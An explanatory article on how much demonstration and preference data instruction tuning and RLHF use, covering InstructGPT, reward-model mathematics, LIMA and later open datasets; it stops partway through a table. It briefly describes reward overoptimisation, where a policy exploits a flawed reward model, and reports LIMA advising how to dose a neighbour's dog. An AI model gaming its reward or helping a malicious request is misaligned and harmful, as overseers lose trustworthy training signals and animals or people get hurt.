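# Why instruction tuning and RLHF need large volumes of data, and where the data comes from

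## What data do instruction tuning and RLHF use, and how much?

Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turn a language model that has learned to continue text into one that answers questions and carries out requests. Both are called post-training because developers apply them after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Instruction tuning, which many papers call supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model on demonstrations, each made up of a prompt (the request the model receives) and an answer to imitate. In RLHF, people judge which answer to a prompt is better, and the model is adjusted to produce more answers of the kind they preferred.

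The open web has few usable demonstrations or judgments of answers, so people or models have to produce them. In the early projects, they usually came from labellers, people paid to write demonstrations or judge answers. Developers often find labellers through a data vendor, a company that recruits them and sells their output. Models now produce much of the material too, and prompts, answers or judgments that come from a model are called synthetic data. A reported figure such as "ten million examples" can refer to human or synthetic data. It is also the amount the developer used, which may be much more than the training needed.

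### Why a pretrained model does not reliably follow instructions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. During pretraining, the training software gives the model a passage, usually from the web, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The software then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the actual next token slightly more probable. After trillions of repetitions, the model has learned a great deal about grammar, facts, code and style. To generate text, the software draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats.

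This procedure makes no reference to what a user wants. Suppose the passage so far is a request for a short story about a bear at the beach. A story is one plausible continuation, but so is a second writing exercise, if such requests tend to appear on worksheets, or a forum reply complaining about homework. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper behind the InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues attribute the problem to a mismatch of objectives, since predicting the next token on a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They add that making a model bigger does not in itself resolve this mismatch.

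Users of GPT-3, the pretrained model from which OpenAI built InstructGPT, had learned to work around this by writing their requests as unfinished documents. One sample prompt in the InstructGPT paper is a numbered list of boys' names that starts with Alfred and Theo and leaves the third line blank. The most likely continuation is another name, so the user gets an answer.

### One prompt through InstructGPT

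The bear comes from the same paper. The researchers made up the prompt on the pattern of real customer requests: the bear goes to the beach, makes friends with a seal and returns home. (In practice a given prompt need not pass through every stage of training, but it is easier to follow one.)

First, a labeller writes the story. OpenAI had hired about 40 contractors as labellers through the freelancing site Upwork and the data vendor Scale AI. The training software treats the prompt and the story as one passage and raises the probability of the story's tokens, given the prompt. The calculation is the same as in pretraining, but the text is different. After 16 passes over its demonstrations, OpenAI had a supervised model that attempts the requests it is given.

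Next, the supervised model writes its own versions of the bear story, and a labeller ranks four to nine of them from best to worst. Each pair of versions in the ranking gives a comparison, a record of which of two answers to the same prompt the labeller judged better. Collections of comparisons, rankings or ratings are called preference data. OpenAI used the comparisons to train a reward model, which is a language model whose last layer has been replaced so that it takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number as a score.

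The last stage needs only prompts, with no labellers. Researchers now call the model being trained the policy, because they regard it as a rule for choosing answers. The policy receives the bear prompt and writes a story, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy's weights to favour stories that score higher. The reward model can keep scoring new attempts for as long as the developer pays for computing time, which no team of labellers could do. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this approach to train systems to play video games and control simulated robots. They argued that paying a person to reward every step would be too expensive when a system learns from hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

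The largest InstructGPT model and GPT-3 both have 175 billion parameters (weights), but OpenAI's labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full-sized GPT-3.

### How comparisons become scores

The reward model has to output a number, yet its training data contain only choices. The bridge is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired contests. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score, and that the chance of answer A beating answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

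$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\sigma(r_A-r_B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give even odds. A lead of 1 point gives A a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 points gives it 95%. Christiano and colleagues point out that Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings estimating the probability that one beats the other.

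Now take one recorded comparison, in which a labeller preferred story $y_w$ to story $y_l$ for prompt $x$. With its current weights, the reward model gives that choice a probability of $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. Good weights make the recorded choices probable. Training therefore looks for weights that maximise the product of these probabilities over the whole dataset or, what comes to the same thing, minimise the average of their negative logarithms:

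$$\text{loss}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

The loss on a pair is 0.13 if the reward model scores the preferred story 2 points above the other, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below. So the pairs that the model gets badly wrong change it the most, and pairs that it already separates well have little effect.

Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the loss, so the scores have no natural zero. OpenAI set one by shifting the scores until the labellers' own demonstrations averaged 0. A single comparison also provides little information, because it concerns only the gap between two texts' scores. The reward model has to generalise from many such gaps to texts no labeller has read. The formula allows for disagreement between labellers, since it makes it unlikely but not impossible that a labeller will prefer the lower-scoring text. Christiano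 and colleagues also allowed for slips by assuming a 10% chance that the person had answered at random.

The final stage needs one more piece of mathematics. A reward model is trustworthy only for answers that resemble the ones it learned from, and a policy that chases its scores will drift away from those. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, therefore subtracted a penalty from the score, and InstructGPT kept the penalty:

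$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

The fraction compares the probability that the policy $\pi$ gives to an answer with the probability that the supervised model gave it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for the difference. Without this or a similar constraint, training tends to lead to overoptimisation, where the policy fits a flawed reward model so closely that the actual quality of its answers stops improving or declines.

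*Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes direct preference optimisation (DPO) as a later method that trains on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. DPO applies a loss of the same logistic form as the reward model's directly to the policy. This raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the rejected one, using the starting model as the reference.

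### What InstructGPT's figures count

OpenAI's three training sets for InstructGPT contained 12,725 prompts for demonstrations, 33,207 for rankings and 31,144 for reinforcement learning. Papers usually round these to 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000. Labellers wrote 11,295 of the demonstration prompts, because customers seldom sent instructions to a model that could not follow them. By the ranking stage an early InstructGPT was in use, and customers supplied 26,584 of the prompts. The reinforcement learning prompts all came from customers and had no human labels.

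The figure for demonstrations may overstate how many distinct ones there were, because some labellers wrote one instruction with several worked cases, and OpenAI turned each set into several training examples by showing the model different cases each time. The answers were also short, averaging 38 tokens for prompts that labellers wrote and 88 for prompts from customers (assuming the lengths are in tokens, as their maximum of 2,048 suggests). Including the validation examples, the human-written answers total about 620,000 tokens, roughly the length of five novels. The prompts bring the total to about 6.5 million tokens.

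For the rankings, by contrast, the figure of 33,000 can greatly understate the amount of data, because it counts prompts rather than comparisons. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, which is 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. The 33,000 prompts therefore yield between 198,000 and 1.19 million comparisons, and Ouyang and colleagues trained on all of them.

These pairs overlap, so they provide less information than a million separate comparisons would. When a labeller ranks nine answers, each answer appears in eight pairs, and putting A above B and B above C already determines the choice between A and C. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a full ranking carries at most about 18.5 bits of information, while 36 independent either-or choices could carry 36. When OpenAI's researchers shuffled all the pairs into one pool, the reward model overfitted within a single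 pass, learning the particular answers instead of the preference behind them. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. Anyone comparing InstructGPT with later models has to choose between counting labelling tasks (33,000) and counting pairs (perhaps several hundred thousand). Both counts are correct, but they differ by a factor of 6 to 36.

### How the volumes have changed since 2017

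Christiano and colleagues needed very little data. Their contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to pick the better clip. With 700 of these choices, most of the simulated robots learned about as well as they would have from the true score. Another 900 choices, collected separately, taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no existing score. But each system had a single goal, and each new goal required collecting a new set of choices.

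Text required more data even when the task stayed fixed. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries to train models to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit. They did not have to commission demonstrations, because people had often added summaries to their own posts. Existing data like this can be far more plentiful than commissioned data. The filtered set held 123,169 posts with summaries, about ten times the number of demonstrations that OpenAI later used for InstructGPT.

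Anthropic widened the task to open conversation. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn, and chose the more helpful one. In a separate collection, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. A conversation produced about four comparisons on average. Eight months later, for *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic had a model judge harmlessness using written principles. This is AI feedback, meaning comparisons or ratings from a model instead of a person, and by the end of 2022 Anthropic was using more of it than human feedback. The same project added 965,442 model-written prompts for the reinforcement learning stage, about 31 times as many as InstructGPT had for that stage.

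Meta collected more human judgments than anyone else who has published an exact count. For *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), labellers wrote a prompt, read two answers from two variants of the model, and recorded which was better and by how much. They did this more than 1.4 million times, about 43 times the 33,207 rankings made for InstructGPT, though each of those rankings required more reading. Comparing with InstructGPT's rankings is fairer than comparing with the pairs inside them, because Meta asked for only one pair at a time in order to gather as many different prompts as possible. Meta collected the judgments in weekly batches, using answers from the latest versions of the model. Preference data on answers from the current model or a close relative of it is called on-policy data.

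Meta published less detail about the data for Llama 3 than for the previous generation. In the April 2024 model card, it reported using public instruction datasets and more than 10 million human-annotated examples for fine-tuning, but did not separate demonstrations from comparisons. In the July 2024 model card for Llama 3.1 8B, it reported more than 25 million synthetic examples and mentioned human-generated data from vendors, but did not say how much.

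Exact counts after that come only from fully open projects and from researchers who reuse their data. In *Tülu 3* (2024), Lambert, Morrison and colleagues released every dataset behind a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. In 2025 the institute's Olmo team published a larger collection, Dolci-Instruct. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026), a study of training settings, reports the size of Dolci-Instruct. *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026) documents an open model for European Portuguese. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes a training run with over three million demonstrations.

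| Source | Year of data | Disclosed volume | Who made the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | 2017 | 700 comparisons per robot task; 5,500 per Atari game | People |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 2020 | 123,169 posts with summaries, about 5% of them held out; 64,832 comparisons | Reddit users wrote the summaries; labellers judged |
| Ouyang and colleagues (InstructGPT) | 2022 | 12,725 prompts with demonstrations; 33,207 prompts with rankings; 31,144 unlabelled prompts | Labellers wrote and ranked; customers supplied many of the prompts |
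| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | 2022 | About 118,000 helpfulness and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons | People judged |
| *Constitutional AI* | 2022 | 135,296 helpfulness comparisons; 182,831 harmlessness comparisons | People judged the first set, a model the second |
| Touvron and colleagues (Llama 2) | 2023 | 27,540 demonstrations; 1,418,091 comparisons | People wrote and judged |
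| Meta (Llama 3) | 2024 | Over 10 million examples of unspecified kinds | People annotated |
| Meta (Llama 3.1) | 2024 | Over 25 million examples of unspecified kinds | Models |
| *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Dolci-Instruct) | 2025 | 2,152,112 demonstrations; 259,922 preference pairs | No breakdown |
| *AMALIA Technical Report* | 2026 | 478,000 preference pairs | A reward model judged, at least in part |
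| *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* | 2026 | 3,007,676 demonstrations; 195,123 preference examples | No breakdown |

In almost every row with comparisons, models wrote most of the answers, and people or other models then judged them. "People" in these rows means that people chose between the answers.

The balance between the two kinds of data has turned over. Llama 2 had about 51 comparisons for every demonstration. Dolci-Instruct has about eight demonstrations for every comparison, and the run in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* had fifteen. A likely reason is the price of an answer. While people had to write the demonstrations, choosing between two answers was the lighter task. Touvron and colleagues also found that their model's answers often rivalled the ones their labellers wrote by hand, and took this as grounds for moving effort from writing to judging. Once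 a model can write a passable answer for next to nothing, a developer can have demonstrations by the million. (Whether so many do any good is another matter. OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections, and both versions did slightly worse on customers' prompts than the model with 13,000 demonstrations.)

Even the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Stiennon and colleagues count 64,832 comparisons in their Reddit data, while *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) gives 92,000 for the same release and Touvron and colleagues give 176,625. The totals probably differ because each counts different parts of the release, such as the comparisons that OpenAI collected for evaluation. Also, not all published examples are used for training. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, a check for missing or malformed messages removed nearly a tenth of the Dolci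 demonstrations before training.

Counts of examples understate how much post-training data has grown, because individual examples have also become longer. *Motif 3* (2026) describes demonstrations that include sequences of tool calls, in which a model works through a problem step by step with other software, and its training sequences contain up to 256,000 tokens. InstructGPT's average answer would fill two or three lines. Each training step of Motif 3 uses a batch of 33 million tokens, about five times as many as in all of InstructGPT's demonstration data, including prompts.

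Some newer data fits neither of the two original kinds. Lambert and colleagues added a stage of reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check such as a correct final number or a passed software test. Each task needs a prompt and a way to check the answer, but no labeller to compare answers. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes the same preference for checkable tasks, with a reward model as the fallback for prompts that have no clear right answer. For these prompts, developers can also use a rubric, a written list of criteria that a person or a model uses to grade an answer.

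### How this compares with pretraining

All of these volumes are tiny compared with a pretraining corpus. Meta pretrained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens. Meta's 1,418,091 human preference comparisons, the largest documented collection, averaged 798.5 tokens each, counting the earlier turns of the conversation and one of the two answers. That makes about 1.1 billion tokens, or about 1.5 billion with both answers included. Even the larger total is less than 0.08% of the number of tokens used in pretraining.

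The text that people typed is an even smaller share. Prompts in Meta's collection averaged 31.4 tokens, so if every comparison involved one new prompt, labellers wrote about 45 million tokens, or one for every 45,000 in the pretraining corpus. They also chose between responses, which took roughly one click per comparison.

The proportions seem similar for Llama 3. Meta gives no average length for its 10 million human-annotated examples, but if they were as long as Llama 2's, they would total 8 billion tokens, or about 0.05% of the more than 15 trillion used in pretraining.

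The low percentages are a poor measure of effort. Pretraining text already exists, and a developer can collect it with software, whereas a person had to read and compare two answers for each of Meta's 1.4 million comparisons. It makes more sense to call these volumes large in terms of human work than in terms of text.

### What developers do not disclose

The companies with the strongest models publish the least about their training data. Lambert and colleagues checked Chatbot Arena, a site that ranked models by visitors' votes on which answer was better, and found that as of 20 November 2024 no developer had released the post-training data for any of the top 50 models. The table's figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come from research done in 2022 or earlier. For the GPT, Claude and Gemini models now on sale, there appear to be no public figures for how many demonstrations and comparisons were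 used, what share came from people, or how much data the developers collected and discarded.

Reports on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, can also omit how much data was used. *Motif 3* traces its demonstrations mainly to the Nemotron family of public datasets, plus other collected and synthetic data. It lists the subjects the mixture covers but gives no quantities. The Arcee report mentions prompts that people wrote and instructions that stronger "teacher" models generated, but does not give the proportions. Training on a teacher's output is a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another, usually stronger one.

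Estimates of how many human comparisons go into a commercial assistant therefore still rely heavily on Meta's count for Llama 2, because little else of that size is available. The count is more than three years old and describes a model that its successors have long surpassed.

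## How many demonstrations does instruction tuning need?

In published work, developers have used from 12,725 demonstrations, for InstructGPT, to three million, in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*. To find out how many a model needs, researchers train copies of it on sets of different sizes and look for the point where scores stop rising. In some experiments that point came at about a thousand examples, and in others scores were still rising at 15 million, the full size of the collection. Differences in what the models had to learn explain much of this conflict. About a thousand good examples can teach a capable pretrained model to respond in the manner of an assistant, but learning a wide range of tasks or a difficult skill takes more.

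### More tasks or more examples

The first large instruction-tuning sets were cheap, because their makers reused datasets that researchers had already built for tasks such as translation or judging whether a film review is positive. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, took 62 of these datasets, wrote ten instruction templates for each and trained FLAN, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. They sorted the datasets into 12 clusters of similar tasks and tested the model only on clusters that they had left out of its training. As they went from one training cluster to seven, the average score on three unseen clusters kept rising and showed no sign of levelling off. (Sentiment analysis was the exception, and added almost nothing.)

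T0, an 11-billion-parameter model, followed the same pattern. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) found in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* that median scores on five unseen datasets rose when they increased the number of training datasets from 39 to 49, and rose again at 55. Median scores also improved on 8 of 11 unseen datasets when each training dataset had an average of 5.7 differently worded instructions instead of one.

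Adding a dataset adds both a new task and many new examples, so these results leave it unclear whether variety or volume was responsible. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, varied the two separately. With 88 contributors, they assembled 1,616 tasks, averaging 3,106 examples each. They trained models on up to 757 tasks and tested them on 119 others. Each doubling of the number of training tasks raised the score by about the same amount, but the score levelled off at 64 examples per task. For 757 tasks, that is about 48,000 examples, or roughly 2% of those available for these tasks.

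Google's next collection had 1,836 tasks and about 15 million examples. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained models of five sizes on random selections ranging from 8 tasks to the full set. On MMLU, a test of exam-style questions in 57 subjects that was held out of training, all but the smallest model did best when trained on every task. Scores on tasks the models had trained on peaked at around 200 training tasks and then slipped, though less for the larger models. So a developer who cares only about a known list of tasks can stop adding tasks much earlier than one who wants the model to handle unanticipated requests.

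Because the growth is logarithmic, going from 800 tasks to 1,600 improves performance about as much as going from 8 to 16. Longpre and colleagues note that more tasks from one source can eventually stop helping, and they caution against expecting much from further tasks without attention to diversity and quality.

All of these projects scored models on academic benchmarks, where the right answer is often a word or a phrase. People want something different from an assistant, which may be why OpenAI's labellers slightly preferred the model trained on 13,000 demonstrations to models trained on far more examples from collections like these.

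### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), a team led by researchers at Meta, took the opposite approach in *LIMA*. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, with no human comparisons and no reinforcement learning. They took 400 questions with highly rated answers from the Stack Exchange forums, 200 articles from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit and 50 examples from the Super-NaturalInstructions collection, and wrote the other 200 themselves. The full set is about 750,000 tokens, and a single training batch for *Motif 3* is 44 times as large.

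To be selected, a Stack Exchange answer had to score at least 10 and run between 1,200 and 4,096 characters, and the team filtered out answers written in the first person. The team wanted varied questions, but answers that all sounded like the same helpful assistant.

In the main test, crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models, picking the better answer or calling it a tie. They rated LIMA's answer as good or better in 43% of cases against the GPT-4 of April 2023, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 58% against Google's Bard. They preferred GPT-4 outright in the other 57% of its comparisons, a clear win but a much narrower one than most people would have expected against a model trained on a thousand examples. LIMA also did better than the same base model trained on the 52,000 machine-generated examples of the Alpaca dataset.

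The test had several weaknesses. Each model gave only one answer per prompt, and Zhou and colleagues concede that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt can often produce a weak answer from LIMA. The team wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, and the members who wrote them had significant contact with those who wrote the training prompts. The team also chose the final version of the model by hand, after looking at its answers to 50 development prompts.

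Testing on single questions also misses some problems. In 6 of 10 live conversations, LIMA lost track of the request within three exchanges. Adding only 30 example dialogues to the training set raised the share of excellent replies from 45% to 76%. Safety may be harder to fix. The training set had 13 examples of refusals, and LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When a user asked what to slip into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, it recommended an antihistamine and explained the available forms.

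Zhou and colleagues drew the "superficial alignment hypothesis" from these results. It holds that a model acquires its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that later training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, the pretrained model can already produce a good answer, along with many other continuations, and fine-tuning makes it choose the good one. If that is right, a small training set should be enough. LIMA's thousand examples all teach the same style of answer, on different subjects.

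Smaller experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model support the same conclusion. Using up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve the answers, as graded by ChatGPT, but filtering the examples for quality and style raised the grade by half a point on a six-point scale. Stack Exchange's varied questions also gave better results than wikiHow's, which all begin with "how to". The 16-fold result is consistent with the gains from hundreds of tasks, because all the extra examples came from the same site, and Wang and colleagues had also found that adding more examples of the same kind soon stops helping.

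Meta reached a similar conclusion with Llama 2. Touvron and colleagues had millions of demonstrations available from other organisations' datasets, but considered many of them too poor or too uniform. They set these aside, saw better results with a smaller number that their own vendors' labellers had written, and stopped collecting at 27,540. Tens of thousands seemed to be enough, and by then the model's answers often rivalled the handwritten ones, so another demonstration would frequently have shown it something it could already do. (It doesn't follow that 27,540 demonstrations make a finished assistant. Meta went on to train Llama 2 on 1.4 million comparisons.)

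Leaving out bad examples can improve a model, because training adjusts the weights towards every example it processes, good or bad. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) describes large parts of typical instruction data as uninformative or even counterproductive, and argues that they dilute the effect of the good examples.

### Testing the hypothesis

LIMA was one model with one training set. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained 1,070 models, using 12 pretrained models of about 7 billion parameters and ten datasets. For three of the pretrained models, they compared training on 1,000 examples with training on 20,000 from the same dataset. They found no consistent advantage for the larger number, which supports the idea that a small set is often enough.

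They found less support for careful selection. A thousand examples from LIMA's handpicked data produced no larger gains than a thousand from Alpaca or UltraChat, two less closely curated general instruction datasets. Examples from FLAN lowered scores on most benchmarks. The best predictor of success was perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a model. The lower the pretrained model's perplexity on a dataset, the more it tended to gain from training on it. This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis fairly well, since a model should most easily learn to give answers close to those it could already produce. Subject matter also had some effect, as mathematical examples were especially good at raising mathematics scores. It is unclear whether any of these findings hold for much larger models.

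The number of examples is a crude measure of how much a model has to learn, because one example may teach it a great deal and another nothing. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure information in bits instead. They define the complexity of a task $T$, for a model with weights $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a score of at least $\delta$:

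$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\text{len}(P):\text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

A program here can contain a prompt, a set of training examples or a small set of extra weights to attach to the model. The researchers compress prompts and examples using the model itself, so that a token to which the model gives probability $p$ takes up about $-\log_2 p$ bits. A token with a probability of one half takes up 1 bit, and a token that the model is almost certain of takes up almost no space. The compressed length therefore reflects only what the model could not have predicted. The hypothesis is that, for many difficult tasks, a program that is very short by this measure is enough once a pretrained model is available.

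The pretrained models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions. A program of only 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter model OLMo3-32B to 72.2%. At the shortest lengths, the best programs mostly consist of a prompt with a few worked examples, which involves no training. OLMo3-32B needed about 1.2 million bits, roughly 275 times as many, to reach 78.4%. On IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions, the best scores required a little over ten million bits, or about 1.25 megabytes.

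These figures don't translate into numbers of demonstrations. They are upper limits, because no method can prove that a program is the shortest possible. They also leave out the work of finding the program. The researchers may have picked a 545-byte prompt as the best of many they tried, and they had a full training set to draw on.

Other researchers had objected to the hypothesis, arguing that scores on many tasks keep improving with more fine-tuning, whereas a model that already had the ability should reach its limit quickly. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the two findings are compatible, because a little information can produce most of the improvement while the rest may require far more. This seems right, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since they decline to say how short a program or how high a score would count.

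Their results also include some evidence against the stronger reading, that later training adds nothing new. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, their best scores from the pretrained version were 58.4% on GSM8K and 49.6% on IFEval. Starting from the version that had been through its developers' full post-training, they reached 82.8% and 70.5%. Part of the difference may be because the developers had included the training data for both tests. Even so, extensive post-training seems to have given the model something that a short program could not bring out.

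### Reasoning, coding and agents

Reasoning models write out their working, often thousands of tokens of it, before they answer. Developers usually train them to do this on solutions from a stronger model, and some use millions of examples. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) tested whether so many are necessary. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Olmo3-7B, on subsets of an open reasoning dataset and kept the number of training updates fixed, so the model made more passes over smaller subsets. On competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, it scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher after 128 passes over 400 examples than after one pass over 51,200.

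Much of the advantage of repetition seems to come from learning when to stop, which is a matter of format. After one pass over the large set, the model finished only 24% of its answers. The rest ran on until they hit the length limit and scored nothing. After 32 passes over a smaller set, it finished about 89%. The model never trained on the large set for more than one pass, so the experiment doesn't show that 400 examples are better than 51,200 when a developer can repeat both.

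When the number of passes stays the same, more data can still help a lot. Kopiczko and colleagues trained the model for 16 passes on mathematical solutions from a "teacher" with 8 billion parameters. Its average accuracy was 26.1% with 400 examples and 35.5% with 1,600. With solutions from a teacher of only 0.6 billion parameters, the accuracies were 20.6% and 20.8%. Four times as many examples were worth having from the better teacher, and made practically no difference from the weaker one. (Correct answers turned out to matter less than one might think. Training on solutions that ended in a wrong answer worked about as well as training on correct ones, perhaps because the teacher got the harder problems wrong.)

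Repetition can also do harm. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned models for four customers of Baseten, the company where they work. After about two passes, further repetition did not improve the answers, and the models became worse at following general instructions. Tripling the number of fresh examples, however, reduced the error on held-out text in every experiment. Kopiczko and colleagues probably got a different result because they were teaching pretrained models a new way of working, which took many passes, while the Baseten models had narrower tasks to learn.

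Returns diminish faster for some skills than for others. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to extract overlapping, unique and conflicting information, and a quarter of the data gave most of the improvement. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) trained a more general skill, learning from context, and reports that gains levelled off more slowly. The model's score was 13.7 before training, 20.2 after 1,000 examples and 22.8 after 9,625. The first 1,000 examples brought about 70% of the gain, but the curve had not flattened by 9,625.

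Training data for agents, which use other software to carry out long tasks, should cover the uncommon situations in which they go wrong as well as the usual route to success. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake will complete a 100-step task only 37% of the time, since $0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$. The developers of *Motif 3* used a preliminary model to identify the decisions at which failed attempts tended to go wrong, then generated related cases and collected corrected continuations. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter agent trained on long records of attempted tasks in many fields, including machine learning engineering. Even its examples of plain instruction following average about 3,000 tokens, four times LIMA's average.

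These are good reasons to expect that reasoning, coding and agent skills need more data than a conversational manner does. The millions of examples in current training sets are weaker evidence, because developers can use models to generate demonstrations so cheaply that they have little incentive to find the smallest number that works.

### What pretraining has to supply

A small set of demonstrations works only if the model has already learned the rest in pretraining. Instruction tuning lowered FLAN's scores on unseen tasks when the model had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and Wei and colleagues suggest that learning about 40 training tasks had used up the smaller models' capacity. But Sanh and colleagues saw improvements at 3 billion parameters with a different kind of pretraining and more varied prompts, so size can't be the whole explanation.

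At the extreme, demonstrations can replace ordinary pretraining text altogether. In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) use about 18 million templates, based on real users' requests, to turn web documents into billions of instructions with answers. They propose training a model on these from the start. Such a model has to learn about the world from the demonstrations as well as how to respond, so it needs as many of them as other models need web pages.

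Most developers start from a strong pretrained model, so the number of demonstrations they need depends on what the model still lacks. A thousand or so varied, high-quality examples are a reasonable first attempt at teaching an assistant's manner. A missing format or a simple type of task may take only a few dozen more, judging by LIMA's 30 dialogues and the plateau at 64 examples per task. A skill the model performs badly could take thousands or far more, and whether the extra examples help at all may depend on the quality of the teacher.

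## Why does a reward model need so many comparisons?

Meta used far more comparisons than demonstrations to train Llama 2, partly because a choice between two answers provides far less information than a written answer. Another reason is that when the reward model is used to train the policy, the policy generates answers that no labeller has read and learns to favour whichever ones score highest. It therefore tends to produce answers that the reward model mistakenly scores too highly.

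### How much information a comparison contains

A choice between two answers can provide at most 1 bit of information, and disagreement between labellers reduces this. Ouyang and colleagues found that the labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group who produced none of that data agreed 77.3% of the time. People choosing at random would agree half the time.

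Converting agreement into information requires some assumptions. Suppose that one answer in every pair is truly better, that it is equally likely to be either one, and that each labeller picks it with the same probability $q$, independently of the others. Two labellers then agree if they are both right or both wrong:

$$q^2+(1-q)^2=0.726$$

This gives $q\approx 0.84$. The information that a label provides about the better answer is 1 bit minus the uncertainty that remains:

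$$I=1+q\log_2 q+(1-q)\log_2(1-q)\approx 0.36\text{ bits}$$

At this rate it takes almost three labels to provide 1 bit. If Meta's labellers were about as consistent as OpenAI's, their 1.4 million choices contain at most 63 kilobytes of information, the size of a small image file. (Meta's labellers also rated how much better the chosen answer was, which adds something.)

None of the assumptions is quite true. For some pairs, neither answer is better and the choice is a matter of taste. Labellers with the same training may make the same mistakes, which would make them agree more often than their accuracy would suggest. And some pairs are much harder than others. If labellers always agreed on 45% of pairs and guessed on the rest, they would also agree about 72.6% of the time, but only the labels on that 45% would provide any information, one full bit each.

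A demonstration contains much more information than a comparison label. Suppose a labeller writes an answer of 300 tokens, and the model would have given each token a probability of one half. The answer then contains 300 bits, about as much as 840 comparison labels at 0.36 bits each. Much of that information concerns the writer's particular wording, which may be of little use, so a demonstration isn't necessarily worth 840 comparisons. But the difference helps explain how a thousand demonstrations can change a model's behaviour so much.

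Noisy labels also make reward models look less accurate than they are. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by labellers in the held-out group. Under the assumptions above, even a perfect reward model would match only 84% of the labels, because the other 16% are wrong. A score of 72.4% therefore corresponds to picking the truly better answer about 83% of the time, nearly as often as a single labeller does.

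### Close pairs

The difficulty of a pair has a large effect. Meta asked its labellers to rate each preference on a four-point scale, then tested its two reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness, on each level separately:

| Labeller's rating of the chosen answer | Safety reward model on safety pairs | Helpfulness reward model on helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% |
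| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% |
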